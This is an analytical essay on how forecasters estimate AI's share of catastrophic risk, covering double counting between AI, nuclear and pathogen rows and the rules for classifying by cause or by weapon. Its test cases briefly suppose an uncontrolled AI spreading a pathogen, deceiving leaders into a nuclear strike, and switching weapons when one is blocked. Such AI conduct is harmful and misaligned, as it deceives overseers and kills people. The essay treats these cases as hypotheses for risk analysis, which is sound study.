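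This wording classifies by the means of killing. Cases 3, 4 and 5 all count if enough people die, and nobody has to decide whether an AI system was to blame. But the 5% doesn't show how much of the danger comes from AI. Participants with high forecasts mentioned new military technology, disinformation and misunderstanding, any of which might or might not involve AI.

The results are also hard to compare with the XPT's. Forecasters should consider ten million deaths more likely than the deaths of 10% of humanity (about 800 million people). But the superforecasters in this study gave ten million deaths a 1% chance by 2045, whereas those in the XPT gave the higher threshold a 1.8% chance by 2050, and five extra years can't explain that gap. Differences between panels can evidently outweigh differences in wording, so comparing studies is a poor way to measure the effect of wording.

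Williams and colleagues also asked about three ways a nuclear weapon might go off outside a test. In a deliberate detonation, a state attacks on accurate information. In an inadvertent one, it "mistakenly concludes that it is under attack" and strikes back. In an accidental one, the weapon explodes "without direction from leaders". Participants estimated the chance of each by 2030 and how it would change their forecast of 10 million deaths by 2045.

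| Type of detonation | Chance by 2030, experts | Chance by 2030, superforecasters | Change in experts' 2045 forecast | Change in superforecasters' 2045 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1% | 0.5% | 4 times higher | 6.7 times higher |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 times higher | 3 times higher |
| Accidental | 1% | 0.05% | None | None |

Case 3 is an inadvertent detonation whether or not the warning system uses AI. Case 5 is a deliberate one if leaders understand the situation and strike because they fear losing the race. Case 4 is inadvertent if the uncontrolled AI deceives leaders into ordering a strike. If the AI takes over the command system and launches the missiles itself, the detonation is accidental by this definition because leaders gave no direction.

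Participants can't have had that second version in mind. The median participant said an accidental detonation would not change their forecast, and about 15% said they would lower theirs, some because the shock might push governments to reduce the danger. If participants considered case 4, they probably did so only in their overall forecast.

One policy that the study tested explicitly concerns AI. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, all nuclear powers, would agree on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and would stop using high-risk models there. The median expert estimated that this would cut the risk of 10 million deaths by 20%, and the median superforecaster estimated 7%. Experts gave the policy a 20% chance of adoption, the highest among the study's six general policies.

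Williams and colleagues told participants to count only a policy's own effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states. The 20% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how much these uses of AI contribute to nuclear risk. The method resembles Ord's test for a risk factor.

AI's total contribution could be larger, because the policy would not bind India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel and would not address AI-generated disinformation or drones that track missile submarines. Submarine tracking may matter less than Maas and colleagues feared, though, since the median participant would not have changed their forecast if submarines became easier to detect.

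Policies can overlap, as Ord's risk factors do. Another of the six policies would have every nuclear-armed state review its systems for ways that false alarms, malfunctions or human error could lead to a launch. Experts thought this would also cut the risk by 20%. Either policy might prevent case 3, so adding the two reductions would count some prevented wars twice.

The experts may have allowed for such overlaps. Multiplying their medians for the six policies gives a combined cut of 65%, but their median answer for all six together was 50%. The superforecasters showed the opposite pattern, with 36% from multiplication and 42% for the package. Medians don't combine exactly, so both comparisons are weak evidence.

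### When AI counts as the cause

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that the short wording of the XPT's question on AI and extinction left out, and adopts it for a study that asked people what future events would change their minds about AI risk. Under this definition, extinction is due to AI if AI is the "direct or proximate cause" of the deaths. This includes events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" AI's substantial involvement within the year before.

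An AI-enabled pandemic or war can therefore qualify as AI-caused, even if people release the pathogen or launch the missiles. Cases 1 and 4 clearly do if fewer than 5,000 people survive. But the definition doesn't remove these events from the nuclear or pathogen questions, so the XPT's questions still overlap.

The "but for" test could exclude attacks that AI made much more likely. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of making a deadly virus alone and a 60% chance with an AI system's help. AI has tripled the danger, but the attack was not extremely unlikely without it, so a successful attack might not count. The same problem arises in Case 3, where a false warning on a quiet day could qualify as the cause of a nuclear war, but the same warning during a crisis already close to war might not.

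The one-year limit could exclude a pathogen that a group designed with an AI system's help, stored for two years and released without further help. It is also unclear when the year ends. If "the event" is the fall of the population below 5,000, a nuclear winter might take more than a year to cause it, and the false warning that started the war would then come too early to count.

McCaslin and colleagues drew 75 forecasting questions from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, and some of the questions treat causes differently. One is whether AI systems will cause more than a million deaths by 2050 that the people nominally in control of them did not intend. A yes also requires that the world's response do little to prevent a repeat. Another is whether an AI system will cause at least 100 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in an incident that later analyses can't attribute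 entirely to human error or malice.

| Test case | Extinction due to AI | A million unintended deaths | A hundred deaths not entirely due to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncontrolled AI spreads a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. People use AI to make and spread one | Only if extremely unlikely without AI | No | Arguable |
| 3. AI warning error leads to a nuclear strike | Only if extremely unlikely without AI | Arguable | Yes |
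| 4. Uncontrolled AI brings about a nuclear exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. AI rivalry leads to nuclear war | Doubtful | No | No |

In the middle column, the intention test settles case 2 because the attackers want people to die. It works less well for case 3, where the leaders who order the strike mean to kill people but the operators of the warning system did not mean it to report a false attack. A panel of experts would have to decide whose intention matters.

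The interview notes behind the question on a million deaths list the loss of human control over military systems and "war caused by AI systems" among its examples. Another question, about deaths or damage from misaligned AI, mentions the "release of an infectious agent" as one way an AI system might cause them. The people who proposed and wrote these questions evidently saw wars and pathogens as ways for AI to do harm, and did not think their involvement would move an event out of the AI row.

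The forecasts suggest that the superforecasters in this study counted at least some deaths from extinction-level pathogens in the AI row. Eight of them estimated how each of several events would change their forecast of AI-caused extinction. One event was an expert panel concluding that extinction-level pathogens were possible and likely to become cheap to make. They gave this a 39% chance of happening by 2030 and estimated that it would raise their AI forecast to 1.9 times the original on average. If they had counted all deaths from such pathogens outside the AI row, the panel's conclusion should have had little effect on that forecast.

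Another possible explanation is that a world in which such pathogens are cheap might also have more advanced AI. Participants could take this into account because the researchers did not restrict them to direct effects here. The five AI experts who answered this question lowered their AI forecasts to 0.8 times the original on average. Both groups were so small that this is only suggestive. The superforecasters raised their AI estimates to 1.5 times the original on a similar question, about governments bringing AI into nuclear weapons control or specialists coming to see AI as a main nuclear worry.

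The superforecasters had already taken part in the project that Karger described, an adversarial collaboration between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute's summary doesn't define when AI counts as the cause. It lists the development of lethal technologies among the events most likely to change the sceptics' minds, so they too seem to have counted weapons as part of the AI risk.

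Different ways of classifying pandemics and wars could not alone explain a gap this large. The sceptics would have had to place nearly 20 percentage points of AI-enabled catastrophe risk in other rows, but the XPT's superforecasters gave only 4.8% to catastrophes from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens combined, and humanity could recover from most of those.

The gap narrowed a great deal when the institute changed the outcome and the period. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. A question defined by its cause can include an outcome such as widespread misery, which involves no weapon and would not belong in a list of pandemics and wars.

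### The same weapon with and without an AI ability

Another of the 75 questions specifies both the cause and the weapon. It asks whether, by 2070, a state at war will have killed at least 100,000 people with a contagious biological weapon that AI "played a major role" in developing. A further condition is that superforecasters see at least a 5% chance of more than 500 million deaths from biological warfare by 2075.

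This question covers one version of case 2 precisely, but it leaves out terrorists, uncontrolled AI systems and attacks in peacetime. Researchers would need a set of similar questions to cover all AI-enabled pandemics. McCaslin and colleagues did not include this question in their main survey.

A simpler method is to specify only the weapon and ask for the forecast twice, once as things stand and once assuming AI has reached a certain ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that applied this method to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

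The median expert gave 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% when assuming that, by early 2026, an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

Case 2 clearly falls under this question, and nobody has to decide whether AI caused any particular attack. If the comparison is sound, AI accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, or 80% of the risk in that scenario. Case 1 fits less well, because an epidemic that an AI system starts without human accomplices is not obviously "human-caused".

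The 1.2 points measure AI's contribution only under certain assumptions. One concerns the baseline, which is not a forecast for a world without AI. It already includes whatever help existing chatbots give, along with some chance that AI will reach the new ability:

Baseline = P(ability) × risk with it + P(no ability) × risk without it

Suppose a forecaster gives the median answers, 0.3% for the baseline risk and 1.5% for the risk if the ability arrives in time. If they think the ability has a 10% chance of arriving in time, they must put the risk without it at about 0.17%. The ability then adds 1.33 percentage points to the risk, rather than the 1.2 points between the two medians. A forecaster with these two answers can't consistently give the ability more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%, the entire baseline.

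The ability must also be the only thing that differs between the two forecasts. Someone who hears that AI has matched the best virologists may conclude that AI is improving quickly in general, that more people are using it, or that governments have been slow to regulate it. Each conclusion could change the forecast but has little to do with virology. The nuclear study's instruction to count only a policy's own effects is meant to prevent this, but nobody can be sure that participants follow it.

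The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, a result most participants had not expected until after 2030. Forecasters who stood by their conditional answers should have raised their estimates to about 1.5%. Others might have decided that the test was a poorer guide to real attacks than they had thought, in which case the 1.5% would no longer apply.

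In mid-2025, the organisation Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether access to LLMs helped people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from LLMs.

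A fivefold improvement in the laboratory would therefore go with only a doubling of the danger. On a simple model, some share *s* of the risk comes from people whose chance of success depends on the skill that the trial measures. If AI makes that part five times as large and leaves the rest alone, the total doubles when

(1 − *s*) + 5*s* = 2

which gives *s* = 25%. Forecasters may have thought that most of the risk came from attackers who already had the skill, or that attackers would still face other obstacles, such as obtaining materials or spreading the disease.

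Experts in the 2025 study also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards, AI would seem to add only 0.1 percentage points to the baseline of 0.3%.

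But screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If screening alone lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still be adding 0.2 percentage points, twice as much as it appeared to. To isolate AI's effect, the institute would also need a forecast with screening but without the new AI ability.

Calculating the risk step by step avoids some of these problems, because the modeller decides what changes. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for lone attackers. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters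 who reviewed the model gave similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

The increase is almost sevenfold, compared with fivefold in the institute's study. The figures are fairly close, but one covers only lone attackers and the other covers all human-caused epidemics. A model will also exaggerate what AI adds if its list of steps leaves out an obstacle that AI can't remove.

These studies' estimates can't go directly into a risk budget either. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is thousands of times smaller than an XPT catastrophe, and AI could matter much more or much less at the larger scale. Extending a yearly risk for 2028 to 2100 also requires assumptions about how AI and the defences against it will develop.

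### Assigning each catastrophe to one cause

Another way to prevent double counting is to have forecasters first estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, then divide it among a list of causes so that the shares add up to 100%. The public forecasting site Metaculus uses a series of questions to assign a cause to catastrophes that cut the world population by more than 10%.

Williams and colleagues used this method to ask where a nuclear war might start. Participants assumed that nuclear weapons had killed more than 10 million people before 2045, then divided 100% among possible "primary causes": five pairs of adversaries, such as India and Pakistan, and an "other" category. The researchers reported averages for this question because medians need not add up to 100%.

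The shares can't overlap, and "other" covers anything not listed, but someone must still decide what "primary" means. A war that starts between the two Koreas and draws in China and the United States could go under either of two pairs. A list that included AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics would have the same problem with case 3, so AI's share would depend on how the judge interpreted "primary".

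Forecasters might also favour the cause they know best. Experts who chose to answer questions about the Korean Peninsula gave it a median of 28%, while the other experts gave it 20%. Experts on the United States and China, and on Russia and NATO, also favoured their own subjects, but those differences were not statistically significant. If AI specialists did the same, adding more of them to the panel would raise AI's share.

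Forcing forecasters to choose one category also discards information. If they put an AI-released pathogen under AI, nobody can later find out how much of the AI share involves pathogens, which a health ministry might want to know.

### Asking about every combination

McCaslin and colleagues used a design that keeps this information. They took four possible warning signs, including cheap extinction-level pathogens and a million AI-caused deaths, and listed all 16 combinations of signs that could occur or not. Superforecasters gave each combination a probability, and the 16 had to add up to 100%. On average, they gave a 2.82% chance that both the pathogens and the deaths would occur, in which case they would raise their estimate of AI-caused extinction from 0.94% to 6.21%.

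The same format would work for the rows of a risk budget. Forecasters could give probabilities for a catastrophe that AI helps cause, one in which an engineered pathogen does the killing, both or neither. With the invented figures from the earlier example of overlapping rows, they would answer 8% for AI alone, 4% for a pathogen alone, 2% for both and 86% for neither. Readers could then add the 2% to whichever row suited their purpose, or report it separately. Forecasters would still need a rule for when AI is part of the cause, but they would not have to choose a row for an event that involves both AI and a pathogen.

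Forecasting every combination takes time and effort. Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations, so adding one about nuclear weapons would raise it from four to eight. McCaslin and colleagues considered the task so laborious that they gave it only to superforecasters, and seven completed it.

Working through the combinations may also change what people believe. The average estimate for AI-caused extinction rose from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94% in this one, months later, mainly because two participants raised theirs, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the exercise or events in the intervening months had persuaded those two participants.

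## What the counting rule does to AI's share

One way to check for double counting is to compare the sum of a risk budget's rows with the stated total. If forecasters put the same catastrophes in two rows, the sum should exceed the total. This comparison is possible for the XPT because, as Hadshar notes, the institute asked for the total independently. The sums and differences below are calculated from the published figures.

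| Source | Sum of the rows | Stated total | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, extinction | 17.6% | 19% | −1.4 |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 19.0% | 16.7% | +2.3 |
| XPT superforecasters, extinction | 0.47% | 1% | −0.53 |
| XPT superforecasters, catastrophe | 7.98% | 9.05% | −1.07 |
| XPT experts, extinction | 4.56% | 6% | −1.44 |
| XPT experts, catastrophe | 23.85% | 20% | +3.85 |

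Only Ord's table and the experts' catastrophe forecasts come to more than their totals. But a shortfall doesn't clear the other four. For one person with consistent answers,

sum of rows − total = probability counted twice − probability of causes with no row

so the comparison gives only the difference between two unknown quantities. The 2008 survey shows how easily one can hide the other. Its sum certainly contains a double count, because the 1% for nuclear wars is also part of the 4% for all wars, and the sum is still too low. Without the repeated 1% the rows come to 16.6%, which leaves 2.4 points for causes that had no row, such as the totalitarian government that several respondents suggested. If the AI and pandemic rows also overlapped by two points, those other causes would need 4.4 points. Nothing in the published medians favours one figure over the other.

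The test works best on Ord's table. He set every number himself, and his rows for "other" and "unforeseen" risks should leave almost nothing unlisted, so an excess of 2.3 points looks suspicious. There is an innocent explanation, though. Suppose each row gives the chance of a catastrophe if nothing else happens first, and suppose the risks are independent. The chance of escaping all of them is then the product of the chances of escaping each:

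0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × … = 0.822

That makes the total 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. If the risks are positively correlated, for instance because great-power war raises several of them, the chance of at least one is lower still. Ord's total is therefore about what we would expect if he counted nothing twice. It is also compatible with modest double counting, because "1 in 6" could mean anything from about 15.4% to 18.2%.

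### Why medians do not add

Another problem with the survey and the tournament is that the median of a total may not equal the sum of the medians of its parts. Two invented panels of three forecasters show that the sum can be either too high or too low.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| B | 0% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
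| *Median of A, B and C* | *0%* | *0%* | *0%* | *3%* |
| D | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| E | 2% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| F | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| *Median of D, E and F* | *2%* | *2%* | *2%* | *4%* |

Each panelist's rows add up to that panelist's own total, so nobody has counted anything twice. But the first panel's row medians add up to zero against a total of 3%, and the second panel's add up to 6% against a total of 4%. The first panel resembles the XPT superforecasters on extinction, whose rows add up to less than half of their total. The second resembles the XPT experts on catastrophe, though the experts' mismatch may also arise because AI specialists supplied the AI row and biorisk specialists supplied the pathogen rows.

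Means do add, so they suit this test better. With answers of exactly zero excluded and each forecast for 2100 converted into a yearly rate, the combined mean for superforecasters and experts was 0.120% for extinction by AI, 0.021% for nuclear weapons and 0.008% for non-anthropogenic causes. These sum to 0.149%, compared with a mean of 0.165% for extinction from any cause, which leaves about a tenth of the total for pathogens and everything else. So the means show no excess either. However, a few very high forecasts dominate them, and double counting could still be hidden if forecasters allowed more for other causes than this remainder implies.

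The totals are too coarse to show whether forecasters counted an AI-released pathogen or an AI-started war twice.

### AI's share at its highest

If the totals can't settle how forecasters classified AI-enabled catastrophes, we can still work out how much the classification could matter. We compare AI's published share of the stated total with its share after moving the entire engineered pandemic and nuclear rows into the AI row. This is the extreme case of classifying by cause, since it assumes that AI causes every such pandemic and war.

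| Source | AI's share as published | AI's share after the move | Points from engineered pandemics | Points from nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 60% | 81% | 20.0 | 0.6 |
| 2008 survey, extinction | 26% | 42% | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| XPT superforecasters, extinction | 38% | 46% | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| XPT superforecasters, catastrophe | 24% | 77% | 8.8 | 44.2 |

The higher figures are upper bounds for these two rows, not estimates. If forecasters followed the wording literally, the figures are also too high because they count case 4 twice. A nuclear exchange started by an uncontrolled AI system would already be in the AI row before the nuclear row is added to it.

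The rows that account for the change in AI's share differ between sources. In Ord's table, nearly all of the change comes from engineered pandemics, which fall under case 2. If AI helped enough in half of that row's probability for it to be attributed to AI, AI's share would rise from 60% to 70%.

For an XPT catastrophe, the nuclear row is nearly half of the superforecasters' total, so counting cases 3 and 5 toward AI could more than double its share, while counting case 2 would add at most nine percentage points.

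The milder the outcome a table measures, the more its AI share depends on how it classifies wars. In these forecasts, nuclear war accounts for much of the risk that a disaster kills hundreds of millions of people, but little of the risk that one kills everybody. Superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance and nuclear extinction a 0.074% chance, so the risk of extinction is about 2% of the risk of catastrophe. That is close to the 2% chance Ord gave that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential. For AI, the same ratio is 18%.

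The only figures that bear on how much of the nuclear row might be due to AI come from the 2024 study by Williams and colleagues. In it, superforecasters estimated that keeping high-risk AI out of command systems would cut nuclear risk by 7%, and experts estimated 20%. Applying those percentages to the XPT superforecasters' nuclear row would raise AI's share of catastrophe from 24% to 27% or 32%. The true figure could well be higher, because that policy would address only part of AI's influence. AI's share would approach 77% only under a very different view of nuclear war.

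AI's share of the XPT experts' catastrophe total is 60% as published but 115% after the move, which is impossible. The medians come from different groups of specialists and aren't parts of one whole, so dividing one of them by a total doesn't give a true share.

### Other choices that change the share

The choice of denominator also affects AI's share, in places more than the counting rule does. For extinction, the XPT superforecasters' AI row is 38% of their stated total but 81% of the sum of their rows. By comparison, moving the nuclear and pathogen rows to AI adds only eight points. The stated total is a median of exactly 1%, which people may well have picked because it is round. If it had been 0.5%, AI's share of it would have been 76%.

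Using means instead of medians has a similar effect. Among all participants who gave answers above zero, the median yearly rate for extinction by AI was about 45% of the median for extinction from any cause. The mean for AI was 73% of the mean for any cause, because the people most worried about AI gave forecasts large enough to pull the average up.

AI's share also depends on whose forecasts are used. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. AI's share of catastrophe is 60% on the experts' medians and 24% on the superforecasters'. No plausible reclassification of the superforecasters' rows closes that gap unless it attributes most nuclear wars to AI.

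Hadshar also gives the superforecasters' medians for earlier dates, so we can follow AI's share over time. There are no pathogen forecasts for 2030 and 2050, so only the nuclear row moves for those dates.

| Superforecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of catastrophe, as published | 1% | 19% | 24% |
| The same with the nuclear row moved to AI | 60% | 66% | 68% |
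| AI's share of extinction, as published | 1% | 10% | 38% |
| The same with the nuclear row moved to AI | 11% | 13% | 45% |

The counting rule has its largest effect in these sources on the 2030 forecast, where it raises AI's share from 1% to 60%. This is also its least believable effect, because the wars that forecasters had in mind for the years to 2030 were mostly about Ukraine. For 2100, AI's published share is higher, and the case for moving some of the nuclear row to AI is better, since armed forces will have had decades to adopt it.

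Estimates of nuclear risk vary so widely that the size of the nuclear row can matter more than its classification. The Forecasting Research Institute lists earlier estimates of roughly the same risk over about a century, ranging from 0.005% to 1.58%, although their definitions of the outcome differ. If 1.58% replaced Ord's 0.1% and his total stayed at 1 in 6, the classification of the nuclear row would change AI's share by over nine percentage points instead of less than one.

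### Classifying AI takeovers by means

The reclassifications so far have all raised AI's share, but a different rule could lower it. Suppose half of Ord's 10% for unaligned AI consists of catastrophes in which the AI system kills with a pathogen or a nuclear weapon. (The half is invented, because Ord gave no breakdown by weapon.) Classifying those catastrophes by weapon would take five percentage points out of the AI row and reduce AI's share of the total risk from 60% to 30%.

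If all five points went to engineered pandemics, that row would rise from 3.3% to 8.3%. It would then be half of the total and the largest row in the table, even though no one's view of what might happen had changed.

If all five percentage points moved to the nuclear war row, it would rise to 5.1%, more than the 5% chance Ord gives a full-scale nuclear war of any kind. He would have to raise that figure and also abandon his 2% estimate of how often such a war ends human potential. A row classified by the means of destruction has to mix wars that humanity could recover from with wars after which an AI system prevents recovery, so readers can learn little about either kind from the row's average severity.

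That seems to me a better argument for classifying by cause than any appeal to who deserves the blame.

### Moving probability and removing a double count

The reallocations above all move probability from one row to another, so the total stays the same and the budget still covers the same set of futures. Correcting a double count instead removes the surplus probability, which lowers the total.

Ord's rows add up to 19.0%, with AI at 53% of the sum. If we assume for the sake of argument that the 2.3-point excess is all AI-released pathogens counted in both the AI and pandemic rows, removing it from either row lowers the sum to 16.7%. AI's share rises to 60% if the points come out of the pandemic row and falls to 46% if they come out of the AI row.

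Both corrections are arithmetically valid, but they differ by 14 points. Removing a double count corrects the total, though a reader still has to choose a counting rule to decide which row to subtract it from.

It also matters whether the total is a sum of the rows or a separate judgement. Subtracting an overlap from the XPT's 9.05% would be a mistake because forecasters gave that figure directly. A forecaster who counted an AI-started war under two questions could still have counted it once when asked about catastrophe from any cause.

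### One number for two kinds of uncertainty

Dividing an AI forecast by a total that includes nuclear forecasts also hides differences in the evidence behind the two. Forecasters have almost 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons to draw on, and the Forecasting Research Institute observed less disagreement about nuclear risk than about AI risk.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that analysts stop relying on single probabilities for this reason. In its example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in a star is one in six, because the evidence supports a star on one side. The Plausibility is four in six, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. A person asked for a probability might say one in three, based on the sides already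 seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and a single probability doesn't show how large it is.

For a catastrophe, Lohn would have an expert divide 100% into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. The probability is then C / (C + N). Two rows with the same probability can look quite unlike each other on this scheme, as in an invented example:

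| Row | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% | 1% | 90.1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.9% | 89.1% | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |

In an ordinary risk budget, these rows would have equal shares. Lohn applies the same reasoning to the worried and sceptical groups whose estimates of AI risk differed 250-fold. He shows it is mathematically possible that both groups saw equally little evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. He also mentions the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by AI, and presumes that their confidence in extinction was much lower.

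The mathematics Lohn uses could handle catastrophes that belong to two rows, though he doesn't discuss them, because it lets an analyst give weight to a set of possibilities without dividing that weight among them. If two of the 3.3 percentage points in Ord's pandemic row could go under either AI or pandemics, AI's share would range from 60% to 72%, and a table could print both figures.

More evidence might narrow the gap for case 2, but the dispute over case 3 is mostly about what "cause" means.

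Lohn acknowledges a more practical weakness in the method, which is that different rules for combining experts' answers can give very different results. He takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to certainty that nothing will happen, their combined Belief is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Risk analysts who adopted his scheme to avoid arguments about classification would then have to argue about which rule to use. His simplest recommendation, which avoids this problem, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

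### What a share can guide

People usually want to know AI's share of the risk to decide how much attention AI deserves, but the XPT's participants distinguished between the two. In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on catastrophic risks.

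Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest allocation on every question, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when they divided the $50 billion after the tournament.

Hadshar suggests that forecasters considered AI underfunded at the margin, so an extra dollar or researcher would do more good there even if AI deserved less in absolute terms. Severity could also be part of the explanation. The $10,000 question mentioned "X-risk avoidance", and superforecasters rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The $50 billion question mentioned catastrophic risk, for which they ranked nuclear weapons first. But severity can't fully explain the difference, because before the tournament superforecasters gave AI the most on the $50 billion question too.

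The allocations are ambiguous in the same way as the forecasts. A project to keep unreliable AI out of nuclear command systems could be funded from the AI money or the nuclear money, and participants who wanted such a project may have allocated money for it to either category.

The confusion can carry over into estimates of value. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* includes a calculation in which reducing catastrophic risk by 1% up to 2050 is worth $8.4 billion for AI and $21 billion for nuclear risk. The calculation values each life at $7 million and discounts future benefits at 3% a year. The ratio between the two results is the ratio between the superforecasters' median forecasts of the two risks for 2050.

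A measure that cut both risks by 1% would be worth up to $29.4 billion, but an official with money for AI safety, looking only at the AI row, might value it at no more than $8.4 billion. The $29.4 billion is an upper limit because it counts twice any war that forecasters had included in both rows. It is more useful to judge a measure by the total probability it would remove, which can come from several rows.

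This is also where the two counting rules earn their keep, since each one suits a different kind of control.

Controls on a weapon can protect against disasters with many different causes. Sandberg and Bostrom report that several respondents to the 2008 survey wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten humanity's existence, and weapons that would be harder to launch by accident. Smaller arsenals would limit the damage in cases 3, 4 and 5, and in wars that have nothing to do with AI. The DNA-screening safeguard in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study could also stop an attacker, whether or not the attacker used a chatbot. Anyone responsible for such measures needs a row classified by means, because that row includes everything the measures might prevent.

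Controls on AI can work against many weapons. If developers keep a system from escaping their control, they prevent the pathogen in case 1, the nuclear exchange in case 4 and any method nobody has thought of. A row classified by cause is the right one for estimating the value of that work. The work would be of little use in case 5, where rivalry between governments causes the harm and every AI system may be under perfect control.

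The two kinds of control are not quite symmetrical, because an attacker who is denied one weapon may use another. Suppose again that five of Ord's ten percentage points for AI come from attacks using pathogens, and that a new safeguard would block half of those attacks. The safeguard would remove 2.5 points of risk if the AI system had no alternative, but only 0.5 if it found another way to succeed after four out of five blocked attacks. Someone who saw 8.3% in the pandemic row of a table classified by means would greatly overestimate how much risk pathogen controls could remove.

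A faulty warning system, by contrast, has no goal of killing people that it could pursue by other means. If leaders have more time to check its report, or fewer missiles ready to fire, the war in case 3 doesn't happen in some other form. Weapon controls therefore keep nearly all their value in that case, and counting the war under AI would hide how much they can help.

A workable rule for most of the five cases is to ask whether an agent denied one weapon would switch to another. If it would, prevention has to target the agent, and the catastrophe is best classified by cause, which puts cases 1 and 4 under AI. If no agent would switch, as in case 3, the catastrophe fits better in the weapon's row. Case 5 also belongs there, though less clearly, because rival governments deprived of nuclear weapons could still fight with other weapons.

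Case 2 remains hard to classify because a cult that wants to kill everyone may turn to another AI system, a textbook or a different weapon. How easily it could do so determines which controls are worth paying for. Case 2 also drives the range in Ord's table, so the most widely quoted share, 60%, is sensitive to how easily attackers could switch, which nobody has measured.
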